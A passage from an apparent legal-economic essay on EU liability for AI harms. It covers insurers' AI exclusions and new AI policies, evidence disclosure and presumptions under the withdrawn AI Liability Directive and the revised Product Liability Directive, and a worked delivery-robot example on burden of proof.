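Insurers' recent behaviour supports the warning about licensing, although most of the evidence is American. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed that year to exclude AI from business policies. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. An exclusion proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an unproven allegation could end cover. Some insurers may never use these exclusions, and AIG said it had no current plans to. Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS report, promotes the independent verification of AI systems that the report recommends.

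Insurance cover was better for the injuries and property damage at the centre of Faure and Li's argument. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the insurance industry's think tank, listed both as insurable under ordinary liability policies. However, its overview drew on a 2023 fact sheet that predates the new exclusions.

Many policies do not mention AI. This can lead to disputes over claims, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Customers may not realise this. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. More than 60% of those at medium-sized and large firms believed they already had cover for generative AI, and over 90% of all respondents wanted it. Demand was highest among firms that had suffered severe AI failures, which is consistent with adverse selection.

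Insurers are also introducing new products. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes how some British insurers are writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, while American ones still concentrate on exclusions. In September 2026, CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). In November, Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reported on a policy for small and medium-sized firms, which are the most likely to lack the assets to pay a large claim. Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026) describes a British policy that includes liability cover.

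This piecemeal growth fits the case for deciding separately for each technology whether insurance should be compulsory. So does Jia and colleagues' finding that traditional AI, which performs narrow and predictable tasks, is much easier to insure than generative AI. The American insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims.

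The largest risks remain hard to insure. CSIS found that specialist policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, and a duty that could be met only with insurance would not have counted that money. If thousands of businesses use the same model, one defect can hit them all at once, so insuring more of them does not spread the risk.

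Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed compulsory insurance for AI companies, modelled on the nuclear industry's. In the United States, each nuclear operator carries private insurance, the industry jointly funds a second layer, and the government backs both. CSIS favours preparing a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes, but notes that the United States has only about a hundred reactors, all in known places, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes.

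Experience with cyber insurance casts doubt on whether insurers will make their customers safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and may have financed ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Some AI insurers are trying to do better. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company covers only customers certified under its safety standard, with outside evaluations every quarter. If such checks fail to distinguish careful firms from careless ones, compulsory insurance would still compensate victims but give the firm in the illustration no reason to spend the €30,000.

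## Disclosure of evidence, presumptions and the AI Act

An insurer pays the passer-by with the broken wrist only if someone is liable, and she normally has to prove that the supermarket was careless or the robot was defective. The evidence is in software, logs and technical files that she cannot see. In 2022 the Commission proposed to leave the burden of proof with victims but lighten it through disclosure orders and rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that a court treats as proved unless the other side disproves them.

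AI adds a step to the chain of causation. The supermarket's carelessness may lead the robot to produce an output, such as a swerve, which then injures the passer-by. She may struggle to prove either link, and the two directives treat the two links differently.

### Articles 3 and 4 of the AI Liability Directive

Article 3 of the withdrawn proposal covered only high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them. The Act requires companies to keep documents and logs about such systems but gives injured people no right to see these records. The European Commission wanted courts to provide that access.

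If the delivery robot were a high-risk system, the passer-by would first have asked the developer or the supermarket for the evidence. If the company refused, she could have gone to court even before claiming damages, as long as she presented enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court could have ordered disclosure of necessary and proportionate evidence, while protecting trade secrets. Once she had sued, she could also have obtained evidence from a company she was not suing, after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

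Refusing a claimant's first request for evidence would not have counted against a company. But if a defendant disobeyed a court order in a damages case, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care at issue unless it proved otherwise.

Article 4 dealt with the link between the fault and the swerve. The court would have presumed this link if:

- the passer-by had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence, and the duty in question directly aimed to prevent this kind of damage;
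- the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the swerve;
- she had proved that the swerve caused her injury.

For example, the robot's instructions might exclude crowded street markets. If the supermarket sent it through one anyway and it swerved there, the court could have presumed that the supermarket's decision led to the swerve. A failure to file documents with an authority would not have justified this presumption, because filing is unlikely to affect how a robot moves.

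In claims against providers of high-risk systems, only breaches of certain AI Act requirements would have counted. These concerned training data, transparency, human oversight, corrective action, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The supermarket's relevant faults included ignoring the instructions and giving the robot unsuitable data.

The presumption did not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link herself. This gave companies a reason to disclose evidence. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. The proposal also excluded cases in which a person acted on an AI system's advice, since the damage could then be traced to a human decision.

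### Articles 9 and 10 of the revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive gives claimants similar help. Under Article 9, once the passer-by has sued and made her claim plausible, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. This duty covers all products, whatever their risk class. The developer may have to compile new documents from existing data, and the court can require it to present the evidence in a form she can easily understand. The developer can also request evidence from her. However, national law still decides whether she can obtain evidence before suing or from third parties.

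Article 10 keeps the usual rule that the claimant proves the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but adds several presumptions. The court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage suffered;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

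A robot that drives into a wall on an empty street has probably malfunctioned in this sense. If it swerves in a crowd, a malfunction is less clear, because the robot may have been avoiding a child. If the passer-by establishes a defect and her injury is of a kind "typically consistent" with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

Article 10(4) contains the broadest presumption. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that what she has to prove is likely, but proving it remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. The claimant does not have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make proof harder. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

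### How a breach of the AI Act helps a claimant

| | Proposed AI Liability Directive | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Main defendants | Anyone at fault, including the supermarket | Manufacturers of products and components |
| Disclosure | High-risk AI systems only, but also before a lawsuit and from third parties | All products, but only between the parties to a lawsuit |
| Effect of an AI Act breach | Can establish fault, after which the court may presume that the fault led to the output | Can lead the court to presume a defect, if the duty is a relevant safety requirement |
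| Link to the damage | Claimant proves that the output caused it | Court can presume that the defect caused it |

The AI Act appears only in a recital of the revised directive, so courts will have to decide which of the Act's duties are safety requirements for the purposes of the directive's Article 10. The duty to make a high-risk system accurate and robust seems to fit a claim about a swerving robot, but a duty that protects job applicants from biased software does not.

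The texts also differ on missing logs. The proposal did not list logging among the requirements whose breach could support the presumption against a provider. Under recital 46 of the revised directive, a product is presumed defective if it lacks the logging tools that EU or national law requires. A log may be the only reliable evidence of what the robot did, so this rule gives developers a reason to create evidence as well as disclose it.

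Complying with the AI Act does not protect the developer from liability, because a product that meets every legal requirement can still be less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

A breach of the AI Act can help a claimant only if the duty already applied at the time. *Europe’s Regulatory Approach to AI in the Insurance Industry* (2025), a May briefing by the law firm Debevoise, gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Act's high-risk requirements. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws. Under those later dates, someone injured by a robot in 2026 would have to rely on other safety legislation, such as the rules on machinery.

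### Faure and Li's objection to reversing the burden of proof

The Expert Group's 2019 report had discussed reversing the burden of proof, and some scholars welcomed the idea. Faure and Li replied that it was unclear which element the defendant would have to disprove. They could understand a reversal for negligence, but thought it might amount to strict liability, because developers and operators would find it hard to show they had been careful.

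Faure and Li considered reversing the burden of proof for causation more problematic. If an AI system is opaque, its developer can be as unable as the victim to establish what happened. A developer that had done everything right might then have to pay for losses its system did not cause. They warned that this could stifle innovation and make the risk uninsurable.

Suppose 100 people a year suffer similar injuries near a company's robots, and each injury costs €10,000. The robots cause 40 of the injuries, but nobody can tell which. The company is strictly liable for the harm its robots cause, which comes to €400,000 a year.

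| Rule on causation | Company pays (€) | Multiple of the harm caused |
|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove it, and none can | 0 | 0 |
| Each victim receives 40% of her loss | 400,000 | 1 |
| Company must disprove it, and can for 30 of the other 60 injuries | 700,000 | 1.75 |
| Company must disprove it, and never can | 1,000,000 | 2.5 |

If the company cannot disprove causation in any of the cases, it pays 2.5 times the harm it caused, whereas it pays nothing if the burden of proof stays with the victims. Paying each victim in proportion to the probability of causation would make the company's total payment equal the harm it caused, but it would undercompensate the 40 people the robots injured and pay 60 others whose injuries had other causes. Neither directive provides for this.

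The two errors affect behaviour differently. Suppose a better sensor would prevent 20 of the 40 injuries. If the company always has to pay, the sensor reduces successful claims from 100 to 80 and saves it €200,000, exactly the value of the harm prevented, so the company still has the right incentive to take care. But its activity level can be too low. If the robots earn €800,000 a year before damages, the company will withdraw them to avoid paying €1 million, even though they earn twice the value of the harm they cause.

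If the victims can never prove causation, the company has no financial reason to buy the sensor at any price. It will also keep using robots that do more harm than good. Faure and Li identified a real danger in reversing the burden of proof, but in this example leaving it on the victims damages incentives more.

Li and colleagues recognised this opposite danger in the other 2022 paper, when they discussed treating backend operators as producers, which would require victims to prove a defect. They warned that if defects are too hard to prove, these companies will escape some of the costs of accidents and lose their incentive to prevent them. They wanted any new legislation to address the problem but did not propose a specific rule. Their warning is compatible with Faure and Li's objection, because the more serious part of that objection concerns causation, not proof of a defect. A legislator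 could make defects easier to prove without making companies pay for injuries from other sources.

### How far the objection applies to the two directives

The AI Liability Directive would largely have avoided the problem in the illustration, where it is uncertain whether the robots caused the injuries at all, because the proposal left victims to prove that they did. The European Commission expressly rejected reversing the burden of proof.

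Its presumption concerned a different doubt, whether the defendant's carelessness had caused the AI system's behaviour. Suppose the robots certainly caused all 100 injuries by swerving. The supermarket had carelessly skipped an update, but the update would have prevented only 40 of the swerves. If a court considered a 40% chance "reasonably likely" and the supermarket could not identify the 60 injuries that would have happened anyway, it would pay for all 100. That is 2.5 times the harm due to its carelessness, but no more than the harm its robots caused. It would pay the same as under strict liability, while a supermarket that had taken proper care would pay nothing.

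The first part of the objection, about fault, hardly applied to this proposal, because a court would have presumed fault only if the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order. It applied more directly to the Parliament's 2020 draft, which included a presumption of fault. Even under that draft, the supermarket would only have had to show that it had handled the robot properly, which is easier than explaining how the software reached a decision.

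The revised Product Liability Directive goes further by letting a court presume both the defect and its link to the damage. Li and colleagues want developers to be strictly liable, so they should not object to presuming a defect. If the robot caused the injury but was not defective, a developer that cannot rebut the presumption pays what it would have paid under pure strict liability. The developer pays for harm its robot did not cause only if the court wrongly finds that the robot caused the injury.

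How often this happens will depend on the meaning of "likely" in Article 10(4), which the directive does not define. If it means more likely than not, the 40% chance in the illustration is too low and all 100 claims fail. If the robots had caused 51 of the 100 injuries, all the claims could succeed, and the company would pay almost twice the harm it caused. If a court accepted 40% as likely, the company would again pay 2.5 times the harm. Recital 48 suggests only that "likely" is less demanding than the high degree of probability that national law often requires.

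The presumption for typical damage raises a similar question. Recital 47 refers to damage that the defect typically causes, wording that would probably exclude a defect that causes only 40% of such injuries. Article 10(3) requires only that the damage be "typically consistent" with the defect, and a broken wrist is consistent with a swerving robot but also with many other causes.

Whether these presumptions lead to correct results depends on why proof is difficult. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union justified them on the ground that manufacturers have expert knowledge and better information. If a developer can find out what happened, requiring the developer to rebut the presumption brings out the facts. But Article 10(4) applies only when proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and by then the developer may know no more than the claimant. In those cases,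 Faure and Li's objection still has force. It is much weaker against a presumption based on failure to disclose, because the developer can avoid that presumption by handing over its evidence.

### Li and Faure on insurability under the new rules

In their 2025 paper, Li and Faure argued that the rules can help insurers assess AI risks properly, but can also make those risks less foreseeable by adding to legal and causal uncertainty, adverse selection and moral hazard. The Geneva Association's *Special issue on Legal & Economic Issues of Digital Technologies in Insurance* (2025), a summary from the insurance industry's think tank, adds that they were also concerned about large-scale losses, and stresses the need for clear and balanced rules.

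The rules on evidence could make the risk easier to insure in some ways and harder in others. An insurer may learn more about a robot from logs and technical documents, but courts will decide case by case what counts as "excessive difficulties" and as "likely". In the illustration, the company's annual damages range from nothing to €1 million even though the robots behave identically. An insurer could price a policy for either amount if it knew which to expect. Consistent court decisions might therefore make the risk easier to insure even if they favoured claimants, although the company might not be able to afford the premium.

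Insurance Europe had a similar concern about the AI Liability Directive. It wanted objective criteria for judging the likelihood of a causal link, and a scope limited to actual failures of high-risk systems. Such criteria would narrow the range of outcomes. Under the limit to high-risk systems, people injured by other AI systems would have had to prove the link between fault and output without the proposal's help, even where this was excessively difficult.

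### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it planned to withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement on the text. It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. It withdrew the directive in October 2025.

Insurance Europe argued that the proposal might overlap with the Product Liability Directive and that its uncertain rules would encourage litigation, which outside investors increasingly fund. In its view, this would make European companies less competitive and, on top of the AI Act, further deter them from developing and using AI. The two regimes do overlap for some claims against developers. For example, if a careless developer sells a defective robot that injures a passer-by, the passer-by may be able to sue under both national fault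 law and the Product Liability Directive.

But the proposal would also have helped claimants whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as the passer-by suing the supermarket, or a job applicant unlawfully rejected by recruitment software. They now depend on national law and on other EU rules, such as those against discrimination. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes both 2022 initiatives as a recognition that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in obtaining evidence. The EU has now addressed that disadvantage for defective products but not for careless use.

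Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal in the legal affairs committee, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, had already criticised the Commission's two proposals in 2023 as a "half-hearted approach" because they relied mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He wanted strict liability for certain high-risk AI systems and broader presumptions of defect, fault and causation in other cases. Faure and Li's objection applies more strongly to a general presumption of causation than to anything in the Commission's proposal.

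In July 2025 the Parliament published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study by the Italian legal scholar Andrea Bertolini for its legal affairs committee. He recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. This resembles the single insurance policy for each activity that Faure and Li favoured, since in both cases the victim knows whom to claim from. However, Li and colleagues object to searching for a single best-placed party, and their objection applies here unless the operator can recover money from the other parties afterwards.

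Under strict liability, the passer-by would not have to prove that the supermarket was careless, so she would no longer need a presumption that it was at fault or that its fault made the robot swerve. She would still have to prove that the robot injured her. That may be easy if witnesses saw the collision, but much harder for a patient who became sicker after an AI system chose a drug dose.
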